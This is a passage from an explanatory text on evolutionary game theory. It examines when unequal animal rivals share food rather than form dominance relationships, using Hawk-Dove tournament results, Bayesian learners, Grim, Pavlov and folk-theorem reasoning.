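Hall and colleagues mention that food may be worth more to one rival than to the other, but in their model it is worth 1 to both. Suppose that fighting reduces the winner's payoff by 0.1 and the loser's by 0.6, so that sharing normally stops at an ability ratio of 1.5. If the weaker animal is hungry and the food is worth twice as much to it, the same wounds matter half as much relative to the food, and it will fight back until its rival is about 3.2 times as strong. But the stronger animal prefers fighting to sharing once the ratio exceeds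 2.75, so sharing stops there. A hungry weak animal can therefore get a share from a well-fed rival that would dominate it if both were equally hungry.

A stronger opponent may also inflict worse injuries, but in the model the loser's cost is the same whoever wins. Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, let the cost of losing depend on both animals' abilities. We can apply this idea to the previous example of equally hungry rivals. If the cost of losing is 0.6 between equals and rises in proportion to the winner's relative ability, the weaker animal stops fighting back once its rival is about 1.22 times as strong, rather than 1.5 times, so sharing requires a much closer match.

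The effect could also go the other way. In Király and colleagues' example, being the more able fighter reduces an animal's injuries only while the two rivals' abilities add up to less than a certain total. Above that total, the more able fighter is hurt more when it loses. They suggest this could apply to a quality such as courage, which becomes recklessness in excess.

The sharing condition also assumes that the pair will go on meeting almost indefinitely. The simulations used w = 0.995, or about 200 meetings on average. With fewer meetings, the stronger animal has less to lose by taking the whole item and accepting the fights that follow. Permanent retaliation deters it only if

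w ≥ 1/(2 × (1 − its expected fight payoff)).

As that payoff approaches 1/2, the required w approaches 1. With w = 0.9 and a loser's cost of 0.2, sharing stops at p = 0.586 instead of 0.636, which lowers the largest ratio of abilities that allows sharing from 1.75 to about 1.4. With a loser's cost of 0.6, the limit stays at p = 0.6, because the weaker animal gives up its threat well before the stronger one prefers to fight. Fewer meetings therefore reduce sharing mainly when the loser's cost is low.

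### Could unequal rivals take turns instead?

In this model, an animal strong enough to win most fights has to choose between taking half of every item and fighting. Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011), in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, studied unequal rivals that could not split an item but could take turns. They describe an earlier model by Philip Crowley, in which turn-taking did best when fights were not very costly and rivals either had very similar abilities or couldn't assess each other. These conditions resemble those for splitting, but Crowley's model also fixed the cost of a fight in advance.

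Franz and colleagues let that cost evolve. Their simulated animals lived in groups of ten and differed in strength. During a fight, each animal received imperfect information about its relative strength and gave up once it was sure enough that it was weaker. Natural selection acted on how much evidence an animal needed before giving up, and on whether winning made it more or less willing to fight the same rival next time.

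When the resource was valuable, every simulation ended with long fights followed by stable dominance relationships. When it was worth little, some populations evolved dominance and others evolved turn-taking, in which each animal gave way after winning and held out after losing. Turn-takers fought only briefly, so they lost little by fighting, and their fights revealed little about who was stronger. In contests between the two strategies, the dominance strategy earned more on average because animals using it persisted longer. Turn-taking could still resist invasion in groups, because each strategy's success depended on how common it was.

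Differences in strength therefore don't always prevent animals from dividing food equally over time. In Hall and colleagues' model, animals know the odds exactly, and a slight advantage decides a contest when C is above 1. But if animals can only find out who is stronger through a long, hard fight, an item of little value may not be worth fighting over. Franz and colleagues suggest that biologists may have overlooked turn-taking in such cases, because groups that take turns lack clear dominance relationships, as do groups whose members can't keep one another away from food.

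## Which strategies withstand invasion when rivals differ?

PD Tit for Tat leads fairly equal rivals to share, but only if both use it, and selection might replace it with a strategy that never shares. Hall and colleagues tested this in two sets of round-robin tournaments modelled on Axelrod's. Both animals know the win probability p from the start in the first set, but can learn about it only by fighting in the second.

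### Animals that know who is stronger

The first tournaments included sixteen strategies. Nine were "simple", meaning they ignore p: Always Hawk, Always Dove, three that play Dove at random in 25, 50 or 75 per cent of rounds, Tit for Tat, Grim, Pavlov, and a modified Pavlov that counts a fight as a good result if it wins. The other seven were "informed" and use p to decide how to play.

| Informed strategy | How it plays |
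|---|---|
| Bully | Hawk if stronger, Dove if weaker |
| Nash | Hawk if it expects to gain from a fight, otherwise Dove; if both animals expect to lose, the stronger plays Hawk |
| Mixed Nash | Like Nash, but mixes Hawk and Dove at random if both expect to lose |
| Selfish | Hawk, Tit for Tat or Dove, depending only on its own expected fight payoff |
| Snowdrift Tit for Tat | Tit for Tat if it expects to lose from a fight, unless its rival prefers fighting to sharing; otherwise like Nash |
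| PD Tit for Tat | Tit for Tat if it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and its rival would fight back; otherwise like Nash |
| Informed Tit for Tat | Hawk if it prefers fighting to sharing, Dove if it expects to lose to a rival with that preference, otherwise Tit for Tat |

Each contest lasted 1,000 rounds, with later rounds discounted as if w were 0.995. The costs of fighting were again 0.1 for the winner and 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2 for the loser. For each pairing of strategies, the computer ran 20 contests at each of 500 win probabilities and averaged the payoffs over all 10,000 contests. An animal that took every item would total 198.7 points, and one that shared every item 99.3.

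The results form an invasion table that works like Maynard Smith and Price's payoff table. Each column represents a resident population and each row a rare mutant. A mutant spreads if its entry is higher than the diagonal entry in the same column, which shows what residents earn from one another. If every other entry in the column is lower than the diagonal one, the resident strategy is an ESS among those tested. Hall and colleagues colour the cells red for a successful invader, blue for an unsuccessful one, and white if the difference is less than about 0.2 points, in which case the mutant may spread by neutral drift.

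Only PD Tit for Tat was a pure ESS at all three costs, and ordinary Tit for Tat was not an ESS at any of them. The last column below shows our calculation for one successful invader, Informed Tit for Tat.

| Loser's cost, cL | PD Tit for Tat against itself | Its best invader | Tit for Tat against itself | Informed Tit for Tat against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 99.3 | 114 |
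| 0.6 | 99.3 | 94.1 | 99.3 | 110 |
| 1.2 | 99.3 | 96.4 | 99.3 | 107 |

Informed Tit for Tat can invade Tit for Tat because the latter offers half the food to every rival, however strong. The invader accepts this offer from most animals but attacks those it can beat so easily that it expects more than half an item per fight. These animals make up 36, 27 and 19 per cent of its opponents at the three costs. It averages 0.7 of an item per fight against them, so retaliation doesn't deter it. It can also invade Grim for the same reason.

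PD Tit for Tat has no such weakness. By our calculation, its closest challenger at the two lower costs is Bully, which attacks slightly weaker rivals that PD Tit for Tat would share with. Those rivals fight back, so Bully ends up with less than half. At the highest cost, the closest challenger is Mixed Nash, which sometimes attacks stronger animals and sometimes fails to claim food from weaker ones.

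At the highest cost, every pair forms a dominance relationship instead of sharing, and PD Tit for Tat plays exactly like Bully and Nash. Each animal is the stronger in half its contests, so the average of 99.3 points is the same as it would be from splitting. PD Tit for Tat can therefore be stable even where no pair shares.

Selection also does not necessarily lead to the best outcome for the population. At the lowest cost, animals that all played ordinary Tit for Tat would earn 99.3 points each, but mutants could invade their population. A population playing PD Tit for Tat would resist invasion but earn 87.5 points each, because moderately unequal rivals would waste food on continual fights.

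At the lowest cost, a population of Nash players also resists a single mutant. Nash players fight whenever they gain by it, so they never share with an equal. They earn 78.7 points from one another, while a lone PD Tit for Tat mutant earns 78.6. The mutant earns slightly less because it plays Dove in the first round and gets nothing, then fights like the others. But two PD Tit for Tat players earn much more from each other than from a Nash player. We calculate that they would spread and displace the Nash players once they made up between 1 and 2 per cent of the population.

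### Learning from wins and losses

Animals can rarely judge p perfectly without giving something up to get the information. In the second tournaments, each learner starts out knowing the costs of fighting and how common different values of p are, but not the value for its own pair. It updates its beliefs only after a fight.

Hall and colleagues represent those beliefs by a beta distribution, a curve that gives the relative likelihood of every value of p between 0 and 1. Here p is the learner's own chance of winning, so it can be below 1/2. Beta(1, 1) is flat, which means that the animal considers all values equally likely. Bayes' rule then makes updating very simple: add 1 to the first number after a win and 1 to the second after a loss. After m wins and n losses, the flat distribution becomes Beta(1 + m, 1 + n), and its average is

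(1 + m)/(2 + m + n).

An optimistic animal could start with Beta(5, 1) instead, as if it had already won four fights. The table shows both animals going through the same three fights.

| Results so far | Estimate from a flat start | Estimate from an optimistic start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Loss | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Loss, win | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Loss, win, win | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Biologists disagree about whether animals update their beliefs in this way, but Hall and colleagues report a consensus that vertebrate behaviour, especially foraging, is consistent with such updating.

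Every learner tries to play PD Tit for Tat, and the strategies differ in how they turn uncertain beliefs into a move. There are four families:

- Mean-based learners act as if p were equal to the average of their distribution.
- Median-based learners use the middle of the distribution, the value that p is equally likely to be above or below.
- High-quantile learners play Hawk until they are 80, 90, 95 or 98 per cent sure that p is too low for Always Hawk to be the best choice.
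- Weighted learners mix the possible responses according to how likely each is to be right. With a flat start and a loser's cost of 0.2, they open with Hawk 36 per cent of the time.

Each family had four members with different levels of aggression. These sixteen learners played one another and the nine simple strategies. When a mean-based, median-based or high-quantile learner switches from permanent attack to Tit for Tat, it first plays Dove twice. If it played Dove only once, it and a rival using Tit for Tat would alternate attacks, as happens after a mistake.

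### Why optimism can pay

The mean-based and median-based learners that started with an unbiased estimate were among the easiest to invade. We worked out why from the rules. At the two lower costs, an animal with an estimate of 0.5 plays Tit for Tat, so it opens with Dove. Two such animals keep sharing and never find out if one of them could win nearly every fight. At the highest cost they do fight, but the loser's estimate falls to 0.33 and it yields from then on. An animal that would win 70 per cent of fights therefore has a 30 per cent chance of losing the first one and becoming the subordinate.

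A mean-based learner that starts with Beta(5, 1) doesn't yield at that cost until it has lost five more fights than it has won. If two such optimistic learners meet, the chance that the stronger one gives up first falls from 30 to 1.4 per cent. Optimism also helps against less persistent animals. An optimist that meets an unbiased rival of equal strength becomes dominant five times out of six, after an average of five fights.

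Too much optimism lowers a learner's payoff, though. Two evenly matched learners that start with Beta(5, 1) fight 25 times on average before one yields. The average rises to 81 fights with Beta(9, 1) and 169 with Beta(13, 1), and the two learners meet only about 200 times in total. This agrees with the tournament at the highest cost, where the most aggressive mean-based, median-based and high-quantile learners did worse than some of the more moderate ones.

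McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, found a related result for animals that learn by reinforcement, repeating actions that were rewarded. In their models, which include a Hawk-Dove game, animals readily evolve biases in how they value different actions. Selection often moves the bias to a level at which animals with slightly more or less of it do better, which favours a split into different types of learner.

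### Fight first, then settle

No learner was a strong ESS, a strategy that outperforms every other in its column. Hall and colleagues did not find this surprising, because learners with similar rules earn almost the same payoffs, and the differences can be smaller than random variation between simulations. Several kinds of learner could probably coexist, especially when fighting does little harm.

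Five learners never lost ground to an invader at any of the three costs, except possibly by drift. Two were mean-based, one was median-based, and two were high-quantile learners that required 90 or 95 per cent confidence. All five play Hawk at first and change only if they lose often enough. After this limited period of fighting, they settle into a stable relationship. *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* similarly predicts that young animals should fight hard to find out how strong they are and then become less aggressive. In the paper's experiment, a pig that had lost its first contest and then met a previous winner was more likely to reduce its aggression than a pig that had won.

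Learning takes longest when p is near a value at which the best response changes. At the highest cost that value is 1/2, and the two Beta(5, 1) optimists illustrate the effect:

| Stronger animal's win probability | Average fights before one yields |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.55 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 6 |

Animals of very unequal strength soon find out which is stronger. Closely matched rivals each win some contests, and they lose more in finding out which is stronger, even though the answer matters less because neither has much of an advantage.

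Sharing is similarly delayed at lower costs. With a loser's cost of 0.2, an animal should stop attacking once it believes p is below 0.636. An optimist that starts with Beta(5, 1) and wins every second fight reaches that point after ten fights. Two equally matched animals may therefore fight repeatedly and then share for the rest of their lives, so a biologist who watched only their first few meetings would misjudge the relationship.

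### Why learners can't invade Grim

Grim was the exception among the simple strategies. A Grim population shares every item, however much rivals differ in strength, and no strategy in the second tournaments could invade it at any of the three costs, except by neutral drift. But informed strategies invaded Grim easily in the first tournaments, so whether Grim resists invasion depends on what the mutant knows before it attacks.

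An informed mutant attacks only opponents it can profitably fight for ever and shares with the rest. A learner has to attack to find out which kind of opponent it has met, and Grim never shares again after an attack. From then on, the learner can either fight for its expected payoff or yield and get nothing. Even if it learned p perfectly right after its first attack, without losing any points to do so, the better of these options would be worth an average of 0.37, 0.27 and 0.19 of an item per meeting across all opponents at the three fighting costs, compared with 0.5 from sharing. Its total would be about 74, 54 or 39 points, while Grim players earn 99.3 from one another. Real learners do worse because they also lose points in the fights they learn from.

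The same reasoning applies to learners outside the tournament, because it doesn't depend on how they learn. Each contest in which the learner is stronger is matched by an equally likely one in which it is weaker by the same margin. If both animals would gain from a fight, the two contests together give the learner 1 − C per meeting. If only the stronger would gain, they give the learner the stronger animal's fight payoff, which is always less than 1. If neither would gain, they give it nothing. Sharing in both contests would give it 1, so an uninformed attacker does worse on average than it would by sharing whenever fights do any harm and the animals meet often enough. For the three values of C in the tournaments, averages of about five, three and three meetings are enough.

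Hall and colleagues' conclusion that sharing requires similar rivals and fights that do little harm therefore holds only for animals that can recognise a weaker rival in advance. For animals that can't, Grim can maintain sharing even when fights are very harmful and rivals very unequal, because a strong animal that doesn't know its own advantage can't single out weaker rivals to attack. Even a rough clue, such as body size, would leave weak animals less protected if it let mutants attack only easy opponents.

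Grim has other weaknesses. A rare Grim player can't invade the five most successful learners, so a population that already settles contests by fighting can't easily switch to this kind of sharing. These simulations also leave out accidental attacks, from which Grim can't recover. And drift can gradually replace Grim with Always Dove or with Tit for Tat, which resumes sharing once an attacker stops. If losing a fight lowers a player's payoff by 0.2, we calculate that a learner that gets the odds right after ten fights could invade once Always Dove had replaced about a fifth of the Grim players or Tit for Tat had replaced about two thirds.

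Permanent retaliation can also seriously harm the animal that retaliates. At the highest cost, a Grim player with a 10 per cent chance of winning loses 0.99 of an item in every fight, yet never yields. A variant that retaliated only when fighting back was better than yielding would earn the same in a peaceful population and more after an attack. If this variant replaced Grim, a learner that discovered the odds at once would earn about 99.8 points at the highest cost, compared with 99.3 from sharing, so the deterrent would almost disappear. At the lowest cost, the learner would earn only about 81, and sharing would still be safe.

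### What the tournaments leave out

PD Tit for Tat resists every invader in the invasion table, but the table includes only selected strategies. It leaves out a close relative that uses Grim wherever PD Tit for Tat uses Tit for Tat. The two would play identically against each other and tie exactly, so the relative could spread by drift. Some mutants could do better than tie, because PD Tit for Tat plays ordinary Tit for Tat within sharing pairs, and the alternating mutant beats ordinary Tit for Tat by a small margin.

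Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, give the general reason to expect gaps like Tit for Tat's. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that if the set of strategies is unlimited, drift can lead a population out of any equilibrium, however sophisticated the players. Populations then move between equilibria with different amounts of cooperation, and the mutants that happen to arise matter more than the players' intelligence. Tit for Tat's success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore good evidence that it outperforms the obvious alternatives, but a population could still lose it over many generations.

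The strategies also respond only to the last round, apart from the learners' running count of wins and losses. This rules out unequal turns, such as letting the weaker animal take every fourth item, because an animal that remembers only one round can't count to four. Such turns could spare some pairs continual fighting with the smallest loss, but the tournaments don't test whether they would resist invasion.

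Fighting ability never changes in the model, and what an animal learns about one rival does not affect how it treats the next. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, by contrast, fights can damage an animal's condition, and animals apply what they have learned to new opponents. Past defeats made simulated animals that had held low ranks more likely to lose to new opponents of equal ability, a strong loser effect. High-ranking animals were prepared to fight such opponents hard and suffered the most damage. A history of defeats could therefore prevent two equally able animals from sharing, whereas in a model of isolated pairs they would start on equal terms.

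Animals in groups can also learn from fights other than their own. The review *Game theory in biology* lists individual recognition, winner and loser effects, and bystander effects among the complications. Past results can create dominance even among animals of identical ability. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* reports that van Doorn and colleagues modelled this case and found several evolutionary equilibria. In one, previous winners became more aggressive and previous losers less so. In another, the loser of a fight took the higher position, much like the convention that an owner gives way to an intruder.

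Memory also limits Grim, because a player has to remember every group member that has attacked it. In *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies*, Huang and Wu (2022) studied groups playing a Hawk-Dove game with C above 1, in which each animal could recognise only a certain number of others. They looked for the stable arrangement with the highest total payoff. When animals could remember enough companions, this arrangement was a linear hierarchy, in which each animal dominates all those ranked below it. When they could remember only one, it was despotism in small groups, with one animal dominating the rest, who had equal status. Huang and Wu also describe a model by Doi and Nakamaru in which animals with limited memories infer rank: if X beats Y and Y beats Z, Z yields to X without a fight. When the cost of fighting is low, this inference has an evolutionary advantage even though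 the resulting hierarchy may not match the animals' real strength. Similar rivals in an isolated pair could share at these same low costs, so the pair model may overestimate how often members of a large group share.

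## Do costlier fights make sharing less likely or more?

Hall and colleagues concluded from their tournaments that sharing is stable only when fighting costs little. But in a model all three had worked on with Jasvir Grewal seven years earlier, animals share despite larger differences in strength as fights become more costly. Both papers study two unequal rivals that play the Hawk-Dove game repeatedly. Their findings conflict mostly because of one assumption about what animals do when both would lose by fighting.

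### The 2013 model

In the 2013 model, each animal's fighting ability is a number between 0 and 1. The stronger of two animals wins a fight with probability (1 + z)/2, where z is the difference between their abilities. The costs of fighting also depend on z, and a loser is hurt more by a much stronger opponent. The animals know these rules but can learn z only by fighting.

Two animals meet 200 times, and both are certain to play Hawk at the first meeting. After each fight, they update their estimate of z by Bayes' rule, and each calculates its expected payoff from another fight. If that payoff is negative, its probability of playing Hawk falls by a tenth of its current value. Otherwise, the probability moves a tenth of the way towards 1. An animal that keeps expecting a negative payoff therefore still has a 35 per cent chance of playing Hawk after ten reductions.

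Grewal and colleagues note that if the step is too large, a strong animal that loses a few early fights by chance can end up subordinate. If it is too small, a weak animal keeps fighting, and getting injured, long after it should have stopped.

Two simulations of the same pair show the effect of cost. In both, z is 0.3 and the stronger animal wins 65 per cent of fights. In the first, a fight between equals would cost the winner 0.2 and the loser 0.5, and the pair forms a dominance relationship. In the second, the costs are 0.4 and 0.7, and the pair shares. Yet in both cases the stronger animal would gain by fighting and the weaker would lose, so the stronger would have dominated if the animals had known z from the start.

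The animals' first guess explains the difference. Suppose both start by assuming they are equal, with the narrow uncertainty used in the simulations. In the first case, C for equals is 0.7, so both expect to gain 0.15 from a fight and keep fighting. We calculate that the weaker animal needs about 95 fights on average to learn that it loses by fighting. In the second case, C is 1.1 and both expect to lose 0.05, so they start to back down at once. They stop after about five fights, before they have learned much, and share from then on. The stronger animal returns to fighting only if it gets about five wins ahead before the fights stop, which happens roughly one time in ten.

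Grewal and colleagues also varied z and the costs together. At each cost high enough for sharing, the pair shared over a range of differences in strength, and this range widened as the cost rose. Sharing first appears at about C = 1, where equals start to lose by fighting. The two papers' results therefore conflict on both sides of C = 1. In the 2013 model, similar rivals fight at every meeting below it and share above it, whereas in the tournaments they share below it and form dominance relationships above it.

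### Restraint without retaliation

When both animals would lose by fighting, a single meeting has two stable outcomes, each with one animal playing Hawk and the other yielding. Grewal and colleagues assume instead that both animals come to play Dove. They argue that the risk of retaliation at later meetings would stop either animal from attacking to get the whole item, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

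But their animals don't retaliate. Each one acts only on what it expects from a fight, and it revises that expectation only after a fight. If its rival attacks while it is playing Dove, there is no fight, so it learns nothing and keeps playing Dove. A mutant that always plays Hawk could therefore exploit the whole population. With equal rivals and the higher of the two costs above, we calculate that the mutant would get about 189 points from 200 meetings, barring an unusual run of luck in the early fights, while two ordinary animals would get about 97 each.

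The model's origins help to explain the gap. It developed from *Cooperation versus Dominance Hierarchies in Animal Groups*, a master's thesis in which Grewal (2012) wanted a model that could produce both sharing and dominance. Grewal first tried the two standard methods, searching for ESSs and analysing how strategies change in frequency, but neither produced sharing. In Grewal's next attempt, animals changed their behaviour when a payoff differed from what they expected. If both began by playing Hawk, they fought at every meeting, even when each expected to lose 0.25 every time, because a loss they expected gave them no reason to change. Grewal then added the rule that an animal expecting a negative payoff plays Dove, arguing that the animal might lose the food but its fitness would not fall.

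That gives an animal a good reason to yield to a Hawk but no reason to leave a Dove's half alone, and sharing requires both. The 2013 model describes how a relationship might develop over the animals' lives if they follow this rule, but it doesn't test whether the rule would survive natural selection.

The later tournaments included a similar rule called Selfish. It plays Hawk if its own expected payoff from a fight is more than 1/2, Tit for Tat if it is between 0 and 1/2, and Dove if it is negative. The rules differ mainly in the middle range, where the 2013 animals fight and Selfish plays Tit for Tat.

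Pairs of Selfish animals reproduce the 2013 pattern. With a winner's cost of 0.1 and all win probabilities equally common, we calculate that 27 per cent of pairs share when the loser's cost is 0.2, 47 per cent when it is 0.6 and 62 per cent when it is 1.2. But Selfish can resist invasion only when the loser's cost is 0.2, where it plays exactly like PD Tit for Tat. When the loser's cost is 0.6, Selfish animals average 99.3 points against one another, while a PD Tit for Tat mutant averages 115.2 against them.

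At the highest cost, Bully averages 131.5 points against Selfish, compared with the 99.3 that Selfish players average against one another. Bully is the stronger animal in half its contests, and it takes every item in those because a weaker Selfish animal expects to lose by fighting and never resists. When Bully is the weaker animal, it plays Dove, and in about 62 per cent of those contests the stronger Selfish animal settles for half. Mixed Nash does slightly better than Bully against Selfish, with 135.4 points. Selfish can't return once Bully has taken over, because it averages only 67.2 points against Bully, while Bully players average 99.3 against one another.

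This failure shows that restraint alone doesn't protect sharing, even when fights are costly. A strategy that responds to attacks in some other way might still protect it.

### How unequal could two sharing animals be?

According to the folk theorem, such strategies can in principle sustain almost any division of the gains, provided that the players are likely enough to meet again and each gets more than it could secure without the other's cooperation. If either player breaks the arrangement, the other can hold the defector down to that lower amount, and this threat deters both from breaking it.

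In the Hawk-Dove game, the worst an opponent can do is to play Hawk at every meeting. An animal can then fight or yield, so it can always secure its expected fight payoff or 0, whichever is larger. Half of every item is better than 0. An equal split is therefore impossible only if the stronger animal expects more than 1/2 from fighting, which means that sharing is possible whenever

p < (1/2 + cL)/(1 − cW + cL).

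This is the stronger animal's condition from Hall and colleagues' model, without the requirement that the weaker animal would gain by fighting back. The condition becomes easier to meet as the loser's cost rises, because a fight at any given odds is worth less to the stronger animal.

The table gives the highest p at which a pair shares under three assumptions, with the winner's cost set at 0.1. For comparison, we apply the 2013 rule to animals that know p and face fixed costs.

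| Loser's cost, cL | Total cost, C | Under the 2013 rule | Under PD Tit for Tat | Equal split possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | none | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | none | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.57 | none | 0.81 |
| 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.73 | none | 0.88 |

At a loser's cost of 1.2, the limit of 0.81 is reached when the stronger animal has 4.25 times its rival's fighting ability. A high cost therefore allows an equal split between more unequal rivals, as the 2013 paper suggests, although PD Tit for Tat never produces one there.

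Animals can also share unequally. If the stronger animal wins 90 per cent of fights at that cost, it expects 0.69 from a fight, so it won't accept half. It could still accept three items out of every four, which would leave the weaker animal with 0.25 per meeting instead of nothing.

### Making the attacker yield

When both animals would lose by fighting, they can't sustain sharing by threatening to fight for ever, because each would do better to give up the fight. But they can use the fact that yielding is the best response to Hawk. Suppose they share until one attacks. From then on the attacker must always play Dove, and its victim always plays Hawk. (If both attack at once, they ignore it.)

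Neither animal has a reason to abandon the punishment once it starts. The victim gets a whole item at every meeting, and the attacker would only lose more by fighting back. An animal that attacks gets 1 now and nothing later, while one that shares expects 1/2 at every meeting. Sharing is at least as good if

(1/2)/(1 − w) ≥ 1, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2.

When C is above 1, the pair needs to meet only twice on average, however costly fights are. For equal rivals, Grim's threshold falls to the same value as C rises to 1, so the required number of meetings does not jump at that point. The punishment changes from a series of fights below C = 1 to the loss of all the food above it.

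Under this plan, one accidental attack gives the victim lasting dominance over the attacker. A milder version avoids this by having the attacker yield at the next two meetings, after which the pair shares again. If the attacker fights instead of yielding, the count starts over. If w is at least 0.62, this version works between animals that would both lose by fighting.

The milder version can also work when the stronger animal would gain something by fighting, if w²/2 is at least its expected payoff from a fight. With a loser's cost of 1.2 and a p of 0.7, the stronger animal expects 0.27 from a fight, so w must be at least 0.74. But the weaker animal must play Hawk against a rival that usually beats it and trust the rival to give way. If the rival doesn't, the weaker animal loses an average of 0.57 per fight.

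Hall and colleagues could not have found the permanent version of this plan in their tournaments, because their strategies respond only to the last round. Under this plan, an animal that has just played Hawk and taken the food from a Dove must yield next if it was the original attacker, but play Hawk again if it was the victim punishing the attacker. The last round looks the same in both cases, so the animal has to remember who attacked first. Tit for Tat has no such memory, and its players take turns attacking in the same situation.

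### Why a possible equilibrium may not evolve

The folk theorem doesn't determine which of the possible arrangements, from equal shares to complete dominance, a population will reach. Grewal and colleagues similarly point out that an ESS can resist invasion only once most of the population plays it, so a strategy may be stable yet "inaccessible".

A lone animal that follows the plan to make attackers yield does worse than the Bully players around it. When rivals are almost equal and C is 1.3, each expects −0.15 from a fight. In a population of Bully players, the slightly stronger animal takes everything, and each animal averages 1/2 over all its contests. The lone animal shares with weaker opponents. When a stronger one attacks, the lone animal expects it to yield next time, but the attacker never does, so they fight at every later meeting. If pairs meet about 200 times, the lone animal averages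 only about 0.18 per meeting.

A lone Bully in a population that follows the plan does almost exactly as badly, for the same reason. Neither strategy can therefore spread when it is rare, and by our calculation the plan spreads only once slightly more than half the animals follow it. Tit for Tat needed only 5.6 per cent in the earlier gift game example. A small group of relatives might supply 5.6 per cent of an animal's partners, but is much less likely to supply half of them in a large mixed population.

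The lone animal does even worse when rivals differ more in strength. Grim, like the plan, responds to Bully by fighting after the first attack. At the highest cost of fighting in the tournaments, Grim averaged −16.2 points against Bully, while Bully players earn 99.3 from one another.

Dominance is easier to reach, because an animal doesn't need a partner with the same expectations about punishment. A weaker animal immediately avoids injury by yielding to a Hawk, and a stronger one immediately gets more food by attacking an animal willing to yield. Even a population that adopted the plan would be as open to neutral drift as a Tit for Tat population.

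### A mixture that shares when fights are costly

The tournaments nevertheless contain a stable population that mostly shares at high cost. Hall and colleagues looked for stable mixtures of strategies and found none at the two lower costs. At a loser's cost of 1.2 they found one, with 87 per cent Pavlov players and 13 per cent Modified Pavlov players. They point out that animals in this mixture average 94.3 points, less than the 99.3 in a PD Tit for Tat population, and they concentrate on the PD Tit for Tat population. But at this cost every pair in that population forms a dominance relationship, while animals in the mixture mostly share.

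A Pavlov player switches to Dove after any fight, but a Modified Pavlov player switches only if it loses the fight. In the tournaments, both strategies choose their first move at random and then depart from their rule in 1 per cent of moves.

If one of two Pavlov players attacks by mistake, they fight once and then return to sharing, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. We calculate that, however unequal the two animals are, they share in about 96 per cent of meetings and fight in about 2 per cent. In the rest, one animal takes everything.

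A pair with one player of each kind also fights after a mistake. If the Modified Pavlov player loses, the two return to sharing. If it wins, it plays Hawk again and takes the next item, and then the two fight again. This repeats until the Modified Pavlov player loses, so a strong one gains from the sequence. Two Modified Pavlov players do much worse, because every fight has a winner that plays Hawk again. They can alternate for a long time between fights and meetings where only one of them plays Hawk.

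The average payoffs to the strategy on the left show why both kinds persist.

| | Against Pavlov | Against Modified Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| **Pavlov** | 96.4 | 80.1 |
| **Modified Pavlov** | 101.0 | 48.7 |

Each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, and they earn the same when Pavlov makes up 87 per cent of the population. With C at 1.3, we calculate that animals in this mixture share in about 93 per cent of meetings and fight in about 4 per cent, even though many of the rivals are very unequal.

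High cost makes this possible. A permanent Hawk averages (3 − C)/4 against Pavlov, which is more than the 1/2 from sharing when C is below 1, but only 0.425 when C is 1.3. Bully also fails against Pavlov, averaging 92.8 points, while Pavlov players earn 96.4 from one another. Bully gains when it is the stronger animal, but it always plays Dove when it is weaker, and Pavlov keeps taking food from an opponent that doesn't resist.

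The mixture is stable only against the strategies in the tournament, which left out an obvious mutant that always plays Hawk if it has more than about a 56 per cent chance of winning and otherwise plays Pavlov. This mutant would exploit weaker opponents, as Bully does, but wouldn't give way to stronger ones. We calculate that it would average about 115 points against Pavlov players and could easily invade. An animal that doesn't know the odds could try something similar by attacking for a while, then going back to sharing if it lost too often. This could work against Pavlov, but Grim wouldn't let it return to sharing. Hall and colleagues leave open whether any mixture of simple strategies can be stable when some animals can assess their rivals.

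This kind of sharing is therefore most plausible among animals that can't judge a rival's strength and don't learn much from fighting it. Pavlov also can't spread in a population that has already settled into dominance, because a lone Pavlov player averages only 41.4 points there.

### Which kind of sharing evolves?

Simulations give some evidence about which outcome natural selection is likely to reach. In *Emergence and Persistence of Communities*, Horiuchi (2012) added a Sharing strategy to the Hawk-Dove game. Sharing was more likely to take over the population when the resource was worth more than the cost of a fight (C < 1). Even then it did not always last, because Doves could invade.

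Retaliator, which fights back within a single contest, has the same weakness. Once Doves have drifted in and Hawks have followed, it can recover only if C is below 1. Horiuchi suggests using future models to study how communities limit the spread of Doves, and adding spatial structure and differences in fighting ability to those models.

In *Dangerous games and the emergence of social structure*, Crowley used a program similar to a genetic algorithm to evolve memory-based strategies for a general version of the Hawk-Dove game, instead of choosing the strategies in advance. Turn-taking did best in this model when fights were not very costly.

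These simulations favour the later paper's conclusion over the 2013 one, at least as a prediction of what will evolve, but they don't show that costly fights rule out equal division. When C is below 1, an animal that fights back against an equal does better than one that yields, so selection can maintain retaliation even while Hawks are common. When C is above 1, the animals need a convention about who must yield after an attack, or a population that already plays something like Pavlov. A biologist who found regular sharing between animals with dangerous weapons could distinguish these explanations by watching what happens after one animal takes all the food. Under the convention, that animal should give way at their next meeting without a fight, whereas two Pavlov players should fight once and then share again.

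## Does inequality also undermine reciprocal giving?

Unequal strength undermines sharing in a contest because it changes what each rival expects from a fight. The gift model has no fights, so it is not obvious that a difference in strength should matter there. In this model, one animal gives up k so that another gains b, and between equals the giving can last if the chance of another meeting, w, exceeds k/b.

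In 2010 Marian Dawkins, one of Hall's co-authors, published a paper whose title asks whether asymmetries destabilise the Prisoner's Dilemma and make reciprocal altruism unlikely. Reciprocal altruism is giving that benefits the giver because the receiver gives back later. Hall and colleagues cite the paper when they argue that dominance becomes steadily more stable as rivals become less equal. If the gap in strength is large enough, the stronger animal prefers fighting to sharing and the weaker prefers to give way, so the pair no longer faces the Prisoner's Dilemma that reciprocity depends on.

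This argument applies to gifts if the stronger animal can take by force some of what its partner refuses to give. Suppose it can seize a fraction a of the benefit at no cost to itself. A refusal then deprives it of only (1 − a)b, and we calculate that it has reason to keep giving only if

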